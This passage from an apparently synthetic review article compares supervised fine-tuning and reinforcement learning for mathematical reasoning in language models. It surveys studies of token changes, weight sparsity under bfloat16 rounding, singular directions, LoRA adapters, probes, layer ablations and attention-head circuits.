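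Some of SFT's changes were probably unnecessary for accuracy. When Fu and colleagues applied RL to the SFT model, its average rose to 52.5% while its predictions moved back towards those of the base model.

None of these comparisons isolates the training method, because the SFT solutions came from other models. Meng and colleagues also found much broader changes after SFT than after RL, but they fine-tuned on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A model that learns to write like R1 has to change many tokens, whatever the training method. To measure how much of the difference comes from the data, researchers could fine-tune the base model on solutions from its RL-trained copy and repeat the comparison.

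Wang and colleagues suggest that SFT generalises worse because it makes the model too certain at positions where several continuations are reasonable, while RL keeps those options open. Entropy at uncertain positions rose in their RL runs, but Fu and colleagues found that RL made their model nearly deterministic. Clipping may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues used a looser clipping limit, and Meng and colleagues' models kept higher entropy with that same limit.

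### Why a few tokens can matter

Akgül and colleagues conclude that RL selects among the base model's existing options and doesn't teach new capabilities. The small number of changed tokens isn't enough on its own to show this, because two models of very different ability could agree on nearly all the tokens in a solution. Most of those tokens finish a word, copy a number or carry out a step that has already been chosen.

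Suppose a 500-token solution has ten points where the model must choose the right approach. A model that learns to choose correctly at all ten has changed only 2% of the solution's tokens. But each choice may depend on recognising the structure of the problem or seeing several steps ahead, which can take substantial computation. Similarly, a beginner at chess might list five reasonable moves, including the best one, without being able to tell which is best.

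A solution can also be very unlikely even when each of its tokens ranks high. If the base model gives the right choice a probability of 30% at each of the ten points, it makes all ten correct choices about once in 170,000 attempts. If a solution depends on three choices with a probability of 1% each, of the kind DAPO sometimes promotes, the base model makes all three once in a million attempts. The model may reach the answer by other routes, but a token's place in the top five is weak evidence of whether the model could solve the problem in a realistic number of samples.

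ReasonMaxxer is stronger evidence for elicitation than the token counts are, because 50 problems can teach a model little new mathematics. It may still have taught the model to make better use of information already in its activations. Researchers can test this by steering the base model at the positions where its output differs from the RL model's.

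## Studies that compare weights

Training changes a model only by changing its weights, so researchers can subtract the weights before training from those after it. RL usually changes far fewer stored weights than SFT does. This is partly because the usual number format rounds away very small updates. SFT on a model's own solutions also changes few weights. Researchers have also measured the direction of the changes and how they grow during training, but it is hard to infer from these measurements what the model has learned.

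### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models with their starting models. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. RL left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

Six of the ten RL models learned from fixed collections of answers labelled as better or worse. The other four trained on their own samples, as in RLVR, and kept between 68.5% and 86.0% of their weights unchanged. One of these four, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, kept 86.0% unchanged after DeepSeek trained it from a base model for about 8,000 steps without SFT.

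The source of the training data seems to matter more than the objective. RFT is a form of SFT, but when Mukherjee and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. A version that resampled solutions repeatedly left 69.4% unchanged. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, left only about 7% unchanged when the model had not first had SFT on similar data. Removing the KL penalty and the limit on gradient size from a GRPO run made almost no difference. These results fit the theory that on-policy training keeps a model near its starting point, but some of the comparisons use released models, so the learning rate and length of training may also differ.

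RL's changes were spread across nearly all layers and types of matrix. They were also close to full rank, meaning that the changes to a matrix pointed in almost as many independent directions as its size allows. In the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the average rank was over 99% of the maximum. An update can be sparse and still have full rank. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has full rank, but only 0.02% of its entries are non-zero.

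### Changes too small to store

Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. RL runs often use a learning rate of 0.000001, and the usual optimiser moves a weight by at most roughly that much per step. The weight would need about 60 steps in the same direction to change its stored value. A weight near 0.001 would need only about four, because bfloat16 numbers are closer together there.

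The threshold of 0.00001 also hides some changes to small weights that bfloat16 does record. With a threshold a thousand times smaller, the share of weights counted as unchanged fell from 80.8% to 52.5% for one RL model and from 96.0% to 71.8% for another. For DeepSeek's mathematics model, it fell only from 68.5% to 68.1%.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count with a stricter rule that treats a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is identical before and after training. SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8% of the weights unchanged, and RL left between 36% and 92%. The table shows some of their results.

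| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT (Huan and colleagues) | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RL (Huan and colleagues) | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT (Klear-Reasoner) | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner after SFT | RL | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL (DeepScaleR) | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL (ProRL, first version) | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL (ProRL, second version) | 36.3% |

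The first two rows are the most useful because both models started from the same base model and trained on the same problems. They show that SFT and RL differ in how many stored weights they change, even under the stricter count. ProRL's long training changed more than 60% of the weights, so RL does not always leave most of them unchanged.

A low learning rate explains much of the remaining sparsity. When Zhu and colleagues raised the rate in an RL run, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that storing the weights in a 32-bit format removed most of it without improving accuracy. RL had therefore made small changes to most weights, and the 16-bit format had hidden them. Because SFT often uses a higher learning rate than RL, a fair count of changed weights would need the same learning rate, number of steps and number format for both.

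Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because RL repeatedly changes the same weights. They compared five RL models that different teams had trained from one starting model with different data and algorithms. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two models changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. Rounding could still cause some of this overlap, because all five models started with the same small weights, and rounding is least likely to erase changes to small weights.

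### Training only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the unchanged weights matter by training a model twice. After the first run, they noted which weights had changed. They then returned to the starting model and trained it again on the same data with all the other weights frozen. With an RL method that also scores intermediate steps, the second model scored 72.2% on MATH500 and the first scored 69.8%. The difference is only 12 problems and could easily be chance, but freezing most of the weights did not lower the score.

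The two models also ended up with similar weights. About 90% matched within the original threshold, and all matched within 0.0001. The result at 0.0001 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the starting model's weights would also have matched at that threshold.

This experiment needs a full training run to find the subnetwork. Mukherjee and colleagues do not report a comparison with a random set of weights of the same size, so the experiment shows that a subset of the weights is enough, but not that this subset works better than a random one.

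### Which directions change

A weight matrix turns one vector into another. Singular value decomposition breaks this operation into a sum of simpler ones:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of the input lies along direction v, multiplies that amount by strength σ and adds the result to the output along direction u. The strengths are called singular values and the directions singular vectors. For example, a matrix that triples the horizontal part of a vector and shrinks the vertical part to a tenth has singular values 3 and 0.1. Its principal direction, the one with the largest singular value, is horizontal.

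Zhu and colleagues found that RL barely changed the singular values and rotated the principal directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. They found this in Huan and colleagues' matched pair and in models trained with SFT and then RL. They argue that each RL step can change the model's predictions only a little, which steers the updates away from the directions that matter most to the pretrained model.

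A smaller update would produce the same result without any steering. A standard theorem limits how far the leading k directions can rotate:

sine of the rotation angle ≤ size of the update / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

If SFT changes the weights more than RL does overall, that alone can make it rotate these directions more. Researchers would have to compare updates of equal size to show that RL avoids these directions in particular.

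Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights. They rebuilt each matrix from its strongest terms and called the largest entries of the result principal weights. RL changed these less often than expected by chance. But principal weights tend to be large, and large weights need a bigger change to register in bfloat16, so rounding could again cause part of the effect.

Their training experiment is better evidence because it doesn't depend on counting stored changes. They trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL while freezing different sets of weights. When they trained only the top half of the principal weights, the model moved away from its starting predictions slowly and learned poorly. When they trained only the roughly 70% of weights that were small or outside the principal set, the model followed ordinary RL closely and reached similar accuracy. They could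 choose this set before training, which Mukherjee and colleagues could not do with their subnetwork.

### Whether RL reverses changes made by SFT

RL after SFT can restore some of the abilities that SFT weakened. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, using a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test of generalisation.

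An 11-billion-parameter Llama reached 17.5% on puzzles with changed rules early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end and recovered to 15.4% after RL. Qwen2.5-7B scored 19.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% at the same stages. The test had 234 puzzles, so Qwen's recovery was six puzzles and could be chance.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) describes these experiments more fully and adds one with ordinary mathematics data. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six tests outside mathematics fell from 55.3 to 51.1 during SFT and rose to 54.6 after RL. RL helped only when the model had received neither too little nor too much SFT. In the Llama experiment, the fine-tuned model had to solve roughly 40% to 80% of the training-style puzzles, so that RL had both successes and failures to learn from.

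The first paper attributes the recovery to RL counteracting a drift in the singular vectors. To test the role of these vectors, the researchers replaced parts of a trained model's matrices with parts from an earlier version. Restoring the old singular values had almost no effect, but restoring the old singular vectors changed Llama's accuracy considerably. It had much less effect on Qwen's accuracy on the changed rules.

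The method itself largely produces this difference. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights but only 4,096 singular values, so the singular vectors hold nearly all the information. Restoring all the original singular vectors therefore undoes most of the training, whatever the training did.

Neither paper measures a reversal directly. The plotted angles between the vectors and their original directions were almost the same at the end of SFT and at the end of RL, whereas they should have shrunk if RL had rotated the vectors back. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell the two rotation patterns apart. They also found that RL moved the model's activations slightly further from those of the early version that had generalised best. RL therefore recovered some accuracy without clearly undoing SFT's changes. The matching angles fit Zhu and colleagues' results, since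 a model trained with RL after SFT already has the rotation from SFT, and RL may add very little.

### Straight paths through training

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, studied how weights move during RL by fitting a straight line to the path of each changed weight across versions of a model saved throughout training. They measured the fit with R², the share of a weight's variation that the line accounts for, which is 1 for a perfectly straight path.

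Across 12 RL runs, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three RL algorithms, the median R² for weights was between 0.73 and 0.87. Log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of solutions had similar R² values. A random walk has an average R² of about 0.44, so the paths under RL are much straighter than chance would produce.

SFT had a median of 0.43, but its run is not comparable with the RL runs. According to the paper's list of settings, it used a different model, different data and a learning rate 1,000 times higher than most of the RL runs. Wang and colleagues attribute RL's straight paths to its noisy reward. They argue that random errors cancel over many steps and leave only the most consistent direction. As evidence, they added noise to SFT and its median rose to 0.58, though this is still well below every RL run.

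If the path is straight, researchers can skip some of it. Given weights W₀ at one step and W₁ at a later one, they can extend the line by a factor β greater than 1:

predicted weights = W₀ + β × (W₁ − W₀)

Models extrapolated from steps 0 and 300 of one run improved on AIME 2024 until about step 900, then got worse. Wang and colleagues had more success when they alternated real training with extrapolation. With cycles of 20 real steps followed by 100 extrapolated ones, a model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, compared with about 1,100 for ordinary RL. Those nine cycles contain 1,080 steps, so each extrapolated step improved the model about as much as a real one. Reaching 40% took 900 real steps with a more cautious schedule, a smaller speed-up of 1.6 times.

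Raising the learning rate tenfold lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 32%, because the larger steps also amplified the noise in each update.

Wang and colleagues see the straight paths as support for elicitation, arguing that RL strengthens patterns that emerge early in training rather than searching for new ones. In their mathematical analysis, GRPO keeps pushing the weights in nearly the same direction, which is the average direction that makes the starting model's correct solutions more likely. However, the analysis assumes that the model stays close enough to its starting point for each weight's effect to remain nearly constant, and this assumption already makes a straight path likely.

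Even when the weights move in a straight line during training, the model's abilities can change abruptly. The five-step example from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* showed that steady progress on each step produces a much sharper rise in complete solutions. The evidence from token probabilities is also limited, because Wang and colleagues measured them on solutions written by the starting model, and those measurements can't detect a method that appears only later in training.

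### How small an update can be

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For each adapted matrix, the adapter is the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension is the adapter's rank. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-32 adapter about 262,000, and a rank-1 adapter 8,192.

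Akgül and colleagues found that a rank-32 adapter with between 0.27% and 0.49% of the model's parameters could reproduce an RL model's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues cite *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, which reports that even rank-1 adapters can match full training in RL.

Zhu and colleagues also compared PiSSA, a LoRA variant whose adapter starts from a matrix's principal directions, with ordinary LoRA at ranks of 8, 32 and 64. PiSSA gave no clear advantage, and at higher learning rates its training often collapsed sooner. This agrees with their finding that RL learns poorly when it can change only principal weights.

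A 2026 result suggests that full RL training also depends mainly on a small part of its update. According to Wang and colleagues, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* found that the strongest singular component of the update to each weight matrix accounted for over 99% of the gain in reasoning.

This is compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that RL updates have nearly full rank. Rank counts every independent direction, however weak, so an update with one strong component and thousands of tiny ones still has full rank. Rounding can create these tiny components. If training made an exact rank-1 change, rounding each weight separately to bfloat16 would usually give the stored difference a much higher rank.

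The reward may explain why a small adapter is enough for reinforcement learning. A correct-or-wrong verdict supplies at most one bit per solution, so Huan and colleagues' 1.1 million rollouts supplied at most about 140 kilobytes of information about correctness, which a small adapter can store. The worked solutions used for SFT contain much more text to learn from, although SFT also works with adapters.

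An adapter this small probably can't hold much new mathematical knowledge, so most of the computation must come from the frozen model. This supports the view that training elicits abilities the model already has, although a small change could still make the model combine existing skills in ways it almost never did before.

### Different weights, same behaviour

Very different weights can produce exactly the same model. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this with the values that attention heads pass to their output matrix. They rotated the values by a matrix R and rotated the output matrix to match, so that the two rotations cancelled:

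(V R)(W R)ᵀ = V R Rᵀ Wᵀ = V Wᵀ

Here V contains the values and W is the output matrix. Almost every weight involved can change without affecting the model's answers. Counting changed weights would make this change look much larger than that of any RL run.

Zhu and colleagues tested their theory by rotating one layer of Qwen3-4B-Base before running RL. In that layer, the positions that RL changed overlapped with those from an ordinary run only as much as chance would predict, while the overlap stayed high in the untouched layers. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights causes RL's preference for certain positions. However, each position in the rotated layer holds a mixture of the old weights, so the changed positions would probably differ even if RL had altered the layer's behaviour in the same way.

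Small weight changes can also have large effects. For example, a small change can reverse the model's choice between two nearly equally likely tokens, which can alter the rest of the solution. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which altering the principal weights sharply reduced reasoning accuracy, so an update's effect depends on which weights it changes as well as on its size. To find out what a change does, researchers have to remove it or transfer it to another model, then run the resulting model.

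## Studies that probe layers, attention heads and circuits

Besides comparing weights, researchers examine a trained model's activations, or disable parts of the model and see which abilities get worse. In these studies, SFT usually adds or displaces more components than RL does, and the layers that matter most for mathematics seem to stay the same after either kind of training. But few studies compare models with matched training, and some results conflict.

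### What each method can establish

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Suppose researchers have 1,000 solutions, half of them correct. For each solution they record the vector h at one layer and one token, then fit weights w and a constant b so that

score = w · h + b

is high for correct solutions and low for wrong ones. They then test the probe on new solutions, often using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

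An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also rely on something that accompanies correctness, such as the difficulty of the problem. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested this by using other models' activations to predict whether a model's answers were correct. On competition mathematics, these probes did about as well as probes trained on the model's own activations, and on a set of grade-school problems they usually did better.

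Ablation tests whether a model needs a component by setting the component's output to zero or replacing it with its average over many texts. Using the average usually disrupts the model less, because later layers may depend on a constant that the component always adds. If accuracy falls, the model needed the component, but possibly for fluent writing or the answer format rather than the mathematics.

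Circuit analysis looks for a small set of components, and connections between them, that produces a behaviour. The direct method, patching, replaces the signal on one connection and measures how the output changes. A large model has too many connections to test one by one, so researchers often estimate all the effects at once from the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to small changes:

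change in loss from removing a connection ≈ − (gradient at the receiving component) · (signal sent)

The estimate can be poor for large changes, so researchers still need to disable the circuit's components to confirm that they matter.

### Reading correctness from SFT and RL models

Rahman, Gurugubelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Probing the Origins of Reasoning Performance* that probes tend to predict correct answers more accurately in RL models than in SFT models. According to their published code, they recorded the models' activations as they answered synthetic mathematics questions, then balanced the numbers of correct and incorrect examples before training the probes. They conclude that RL fundamentally restructures how models represent problems.

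Greater reliability could produce the same result without any change in what the model represents. Suppose half the problems are easy, half are hard, and a probe can read only the difficulty. If the SFT model solves 80% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones, the probe's AUROC is about 0.71. If the RL model solves 100% and 50%, the AUROC rises to about 0.83, because every failure is on a hard problem. Balancing the examples doesn't remove this effect.

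A smaller experiment on a single model points in the same direction as Rahman and colleagues' result. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle described earlier. A correctness probe at the end of the solution had an AUROC of 0.912 after SFT and 0.982 after another 100 steps of RL. When they added the probe's score to the RL reward, the model's performance collapsed, so a probe that predicts correctness well can still be a bad training target.

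Comparisons between released models give mixed results. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes that predicted success on competition problems before the model had written anything scored 0.846 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 0.739 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), probes distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones better on versions of Llama and Qwen trained for long reasoning than on the ordinary instruction-tuned versions. The models in each comparison differ in much more than whether they had RL.

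### Following one model through RL

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes during RL instead of comparing two finished models. They used 13 versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, saved every 200 steps from step 200 to step 2,600, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

The researchers took problems that the model had solved and planted an error in an early step by adding 3 to a number, swapping an operation or rescaling a result. The model then wrote the rest of the solution, and the researchers tested whether a probe could detect the error from activations at a later step that depended on the altered one. When the error was an added 3, the AUROC was between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 steps. That variation is within the measurement error, and the other two kinds of error showed similarly little change.

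Bangera and Gupta did detect a change with the same method when they trained a probe to tell early versions of the model from late ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.93 at the final answer token but near 0.5, or chance level, at the intermediate reasoning steps. They conclude that RL changed how the model produces its answer, but not how it represents arithmetic errors.

This stability may arise partly because the task is easy. In a later check with more examples, the average AUROC at layer 6 was 0.983, and 0.998 at the altered number itself, so the probe had almost no room to improve there. Layer 11, where Bangera and Gupta took their main measurements, left more room for improvement, but the AUROC there still showed no clear trend.

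The study also provides little evidence about the start of RL, because the first saved version had already gone through 200 steps. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found in another experiment that about 86% of the growth in the features it tracked came in the first 50 steps. A similar early change in OLMo-2 would have happened before Bangera and Gupta's first measurement.

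They write that a rise in pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9% proves that the knowledge was already there, but they measured the first figure after 200 steps of RL, so it doesn't show what the model could do before RL. The rise also amounts to only three of 128 problems. Single-try accuracy rose by just 3.3 points, from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain.

### How both probe results can be right

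Rahman and colleagues compared RL models with SFT models, while Bangera and Gupta compared early and late stages of RL. One study's probe predicted whether the answer would be correct, and the other's detected a specific error that the researchers had inserted.

RL could improve the first probe's accuracy without affecting the second's. Suppose RL leaves a model's representation of a wrong sum unchanged but reduces its mistakes on problems it can solve. Most of its remaining failures would then be on problems it can't solve, and those failures are easier to predict. This would fit the earlier evidence that RL mainly makes models more reliable at steps they can already do.

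Two other studies suggest that much of the original representation survives. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) compared models at several stages of training and found that later training barely improved their initial representations, although the representations shifted considerably while the models wrote solutions. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) turned base models and their RL-trained versions into embedding models, which convert text into vectors for tasks such as search. The RL-trained versions had no consistent advantage. RL had rearranged the representations of similar texts but preserved the overall arrangement and the information a linear classifier could read.

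A more direct test would train both kinds of probe on the base model, an SFT version and an RL version, with the same solutions as input to all three. If each model were probed on its own solutions, one may be easier to probe only because it writes clearer solutions.

### Whether RL changes which layers matter

Rahman and colleagues also replaced layers' outputs with their averages in the DeepSeek-Math family of models. Deeper layers became progressively more important in the RL models, while importance was spread evenly across layers in the SFT models. If they used DeepSeek's released models, the RL model had been built on the SFT one, so the difference shows only what RL added after SFT.

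In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) found that the layers most important for mathematics were almost the same after each kind of training. They tested four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one trained with RL. They zeroed one layer at a time in each version and measured accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500. In all four versions of each model, the largest drops came at the same layers, which were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Removing one of these layers reduced accuracy by 60% to 80%.

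On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, removing a layer reduced performance by at most 10% to 30%, depending on the model. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates specialised layers for mathematical reasoning. Answer length may explain part of the difference between the two tasks. If removing a layer caused a fatal mistake at 0.5% of tokens, a five-token answer would avoid one about 98% of the time, but a 200-token solution would do so only 37% of the time. The layer would look essential for mathematics even if it did the same work in both tasks.

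The two studies may not conflict, because they used different models and different kinds of ablation. The same few layers could remain the most important after RL while other deep layers became somewhat more important. Nepal and colleagues' RL models are a better test of RL alone, because Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B and SimpleRL's version of Llama had no separate SFT stage.

The evidence on distillation also conflicts. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly across layers, which agrees with Rahman and colleagues' description of SFT. Nepal and colleagues' distilled models, however, depended on the same critical layers as their base models.

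### Attention heads that appear during training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, tracked individual attention heads during SFT and GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems with each method and mapped a circuit every 100 steps. They called a head emergent if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's.

SFT added many heads to the circuit, mostly in the middle and later layers. About half had appeared by step 100, and most remained until the end. Released models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also had many new heads and kept about two thirds of the heads in the starting model's circuit. GRPO added few heads at a time and later dropped many of them. The number of new heads rose and fell with the reward, and the final set was small. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which GRPO tries out heads and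 keeps those that help.

The method of counting heads could produce some of this pattern. A head counts as part of a circuit when its connections score above a fixed threshold, so tiny changes can move a head near the threshold in or out of the circuit. The main SFT run also used a learning rate 40 times that of the main GRPO run on the same data, which would favour larger and more lasting changes.

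The circuits may also reflect the style of an answer more than its mathematics, because Park and colleagues found them by contrasting the openings of answers, such as "To determine the molecular ..." from the starting model and "Okay, so I have this problem ..." from the reasoning model. Under this method, a head that helps the model begin in an informal, exploratory style would count as a reasoning head, and SFT on a reasoning model's solutions teaches that style directly.

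To test whether the new heads mattered, they disabled five to ten of them in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, they disabled heads found only in the starting model's circuit and heads from a circuit for trivia questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Heads disabled | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AIME 2025 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
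| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| New reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 |
| Starting model's heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 |
| Trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

Park and colleagues say that disabling the new heads consistently lowered performance, but this holds only for the smaller model. In the larger one, disabling them raised the AIME 2024 score by four problems. Disabling either of the other groups also raised it by three or four problems, so these scores probably vary too much to show what a few heads do. In the smaller model, the trivia heads mattered far more than the reasoning heads.

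Park and colleagues' own SFT run gave a clearer result. Disabling about ten of the new heads sharply lowered every test score, often to near zero, so the trained model evidently depended on them. But SFT had made this model worse overall. They found that it replaced short calculations with long, roundabout reasoning, and that it failed on more problems it used to solve than it newly solved, so the new heads do not explain an improvement in mathematics.

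They tested the GRPO heads by changing their strength in the starting model. For heads that appeared after 100 steps on GSM8K, a 30% increase raised the MATH score from 56 to 60. Halving their strength instead raised the MATH score to 63, but lowered AIME 2024 from 13.3 to 3.3. If the heads simply carried a useful skill, strengthening and weakening them should have had opposite effects on MATH.

Under GRPO, many more new heads appeared in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct after 500 steps, and they spread across the early and middle layers, much as they did under SFT. Park and colleagues suggest that GRPO had to build broader skills in Llama, which was weaker at mathematics, but only had to refine existing skills in Qwen. If so, how much RL changes a model may depend on what the model could already do.

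### Stronger and more varied connections

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, measured connections between whole attention and MLP blocks in four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of an SFT model and the same model after further training, so the study measures what that training added to SFT. They used the gradient method to estimate how much removing each connection would change the model's loss on its own solution.

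They called the average size of these estimates "activation intensity", although it measures a connection's estimated influence, not just how active it is. They also measured the entropy of the estimates, which is higher when connections vary more in influence. The table shows each model's accuracy on MATH and the results on MATH problems, using the longest part of the solutions that fitted in memory for each pair.

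| Model pair | Further training | Change in average influence | Change in entropy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | +7% | +8% | 46.2 to 52.6 |
| Mistral | PPO | +13% | about 7 times higher | 29.1 to 32.6 |
| Distilled Qwen | GRPO | +24% | +77% | 88.4 to 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | −4% | +22% | 75.7 to 82.6 |

Average influence rose in the three pairs trained with GRPO or PPO. Exceptions appeared when Zhang and colleagues analysed only the first few percent of a solution, but most disappeared when they analysed longer parts. Influence also became less concentrated in a few very strong connections. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RL makes models more flexible by activating little-used pathways, because sampling exposes the model to a wider range of solutions than a fixed SFT set does.

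The DPO pair is evidence against that explanation. Its accuracy rose by 6.9 points, about as much as in the two GRPO pairs, while average influence fell slightly, so an improvement of this size does not require stronger connections. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to DPO's more static training data. That may explain why the connections changed less, but not why accuracy still rose.

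They also limited the analysis to problems that both models in a pair had solved, with solutions of similar length. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out problems that the model could solve only after RL.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to show that the stronger connections cause the better scores. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with RL at two sampling temperatures. At a temperature of 0.6, average influence and entropy rose more during the middle of training, and accuracy reached 51.2%. At 1.0, the changes were smaller and accuracy stalled at around 36.5%. However, temperature affects every sample the model learns from, so poor samples could have slowed both the internal changes and the improvement in accuracy. An experiment to test whether the connections cause the better scores would have to alter the connections directly.

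### Circuit damage after SFT and RL

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) asked whether RL causes less forgetting than SFT because it preserves more of the model's original circuits. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first with SFT and then with a variant of GRPO. To find each model's circuit, they replaced attention heads' activations with those from an altered question, such as one about a different molecule. They then searched for a small set of heads for which this replacement made the model give the altered question's answer.

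The starting model's circuit had 297 of its 576 attention heads. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 heads and included about 52% of the original ones, compared with about 46% for a random selection of the same size. The RL model's circuit had about 296 heads and included about 68% of the original ones, compared with about 51% for a random selection. The SFT model's circuit therefore overlapped with the original only slightly more than chance, while the RL model's overlapped clearly more.

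Because the RL model started from the SFT model, RL seems to have restored heads that SFT had displaced. That would fit the earlier experiments in which RL after SFT recovered some lost abilities. But the search might pick somewhat different heads each time it runs, especially when a circuit contains half of all heads. Rojas Nunez and colleagues do not report how much the selected heads overlap between two searches on the same model, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from training.

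The RL model preserved more earlier abilities than the SFT model, even though its predictions had a larger KL divergence from the starting model's. This conflicts with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that KL divergence predicts forgetting. However, their RL models were trained directly from the original model, while this one went through SFT first and so had already moved away from the original when RL began. One experiment with a single model on science questions is weak evidence about mathematics, but it shows that closeness in predictions does not always go with similarity in circuits.

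### Random rewards and memorised answers

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that rewarding solutions at random, or rewarding wrong answers, could still considerably raise some Qwen models' mathematics scores. The same rewards often did not help Llama and OLMo models.

A random reward gives GRPO no information about which solutions are good. A pattern is on average equally common in rewarded and unrewarded solutions, so the updates that raise and lower its probability should cancel out over many groups. Any lasting change must come from some other part of training, such as clipping, which can strengthen patterns that the model already tends to produce. If one of those patterns happens to help on mathematics tests, scores rise.

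One such habit could be recalling answers from pretraining. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), cited by Bangera and Gupta, Yan and colleagues trace these gains to memorised answers and locate the responsible changes inside the network. This explanation fits Chaudhry's control experiment, in which a random reward lowered a Qwen model's accuracy on synthetic counting problems, whose answers the model had probably not memorised. But this was a single run, and the model and training also differed from those that produced the gains.

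A circuit that becomes stronger during RL might retrieve a memorised answer instead of working it out. This is a particular concern with Qwen models, whose training data could contain test questions. Park and colleagues built most of their circuits from Qwen models, as did Rojas Nunez and colleagues, though on science questions. The risk is lower for Bangera and Gupta's OLMo result and for the DeepSeek-Math and Mistral pairs in Zhang and colleagues' study, but those models' training data could also contain test questions.

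Researchers could check for memorisation by repeating the circuit analysis on problems written after the model's pretraining ended, and on a copy of the model trained with random rewards. If the same heads appear in that copy, they can't be a response to rewards for correct reasoning.

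## Studies that compare internal features

An attention head or layer usually does several jobs, so researchers can find that a head or layer matters for mathematics without knowing what it contributes. Another group of studies splits a model's activations into features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to recognisable properties of the text. In these studies, SFT changes features more than RL does, and short RL runs mostly change how a model sets out its answers. Some researchers also conclude that training creates new features, but their measurements can make an existing feature look new.

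### Splitting activations into features

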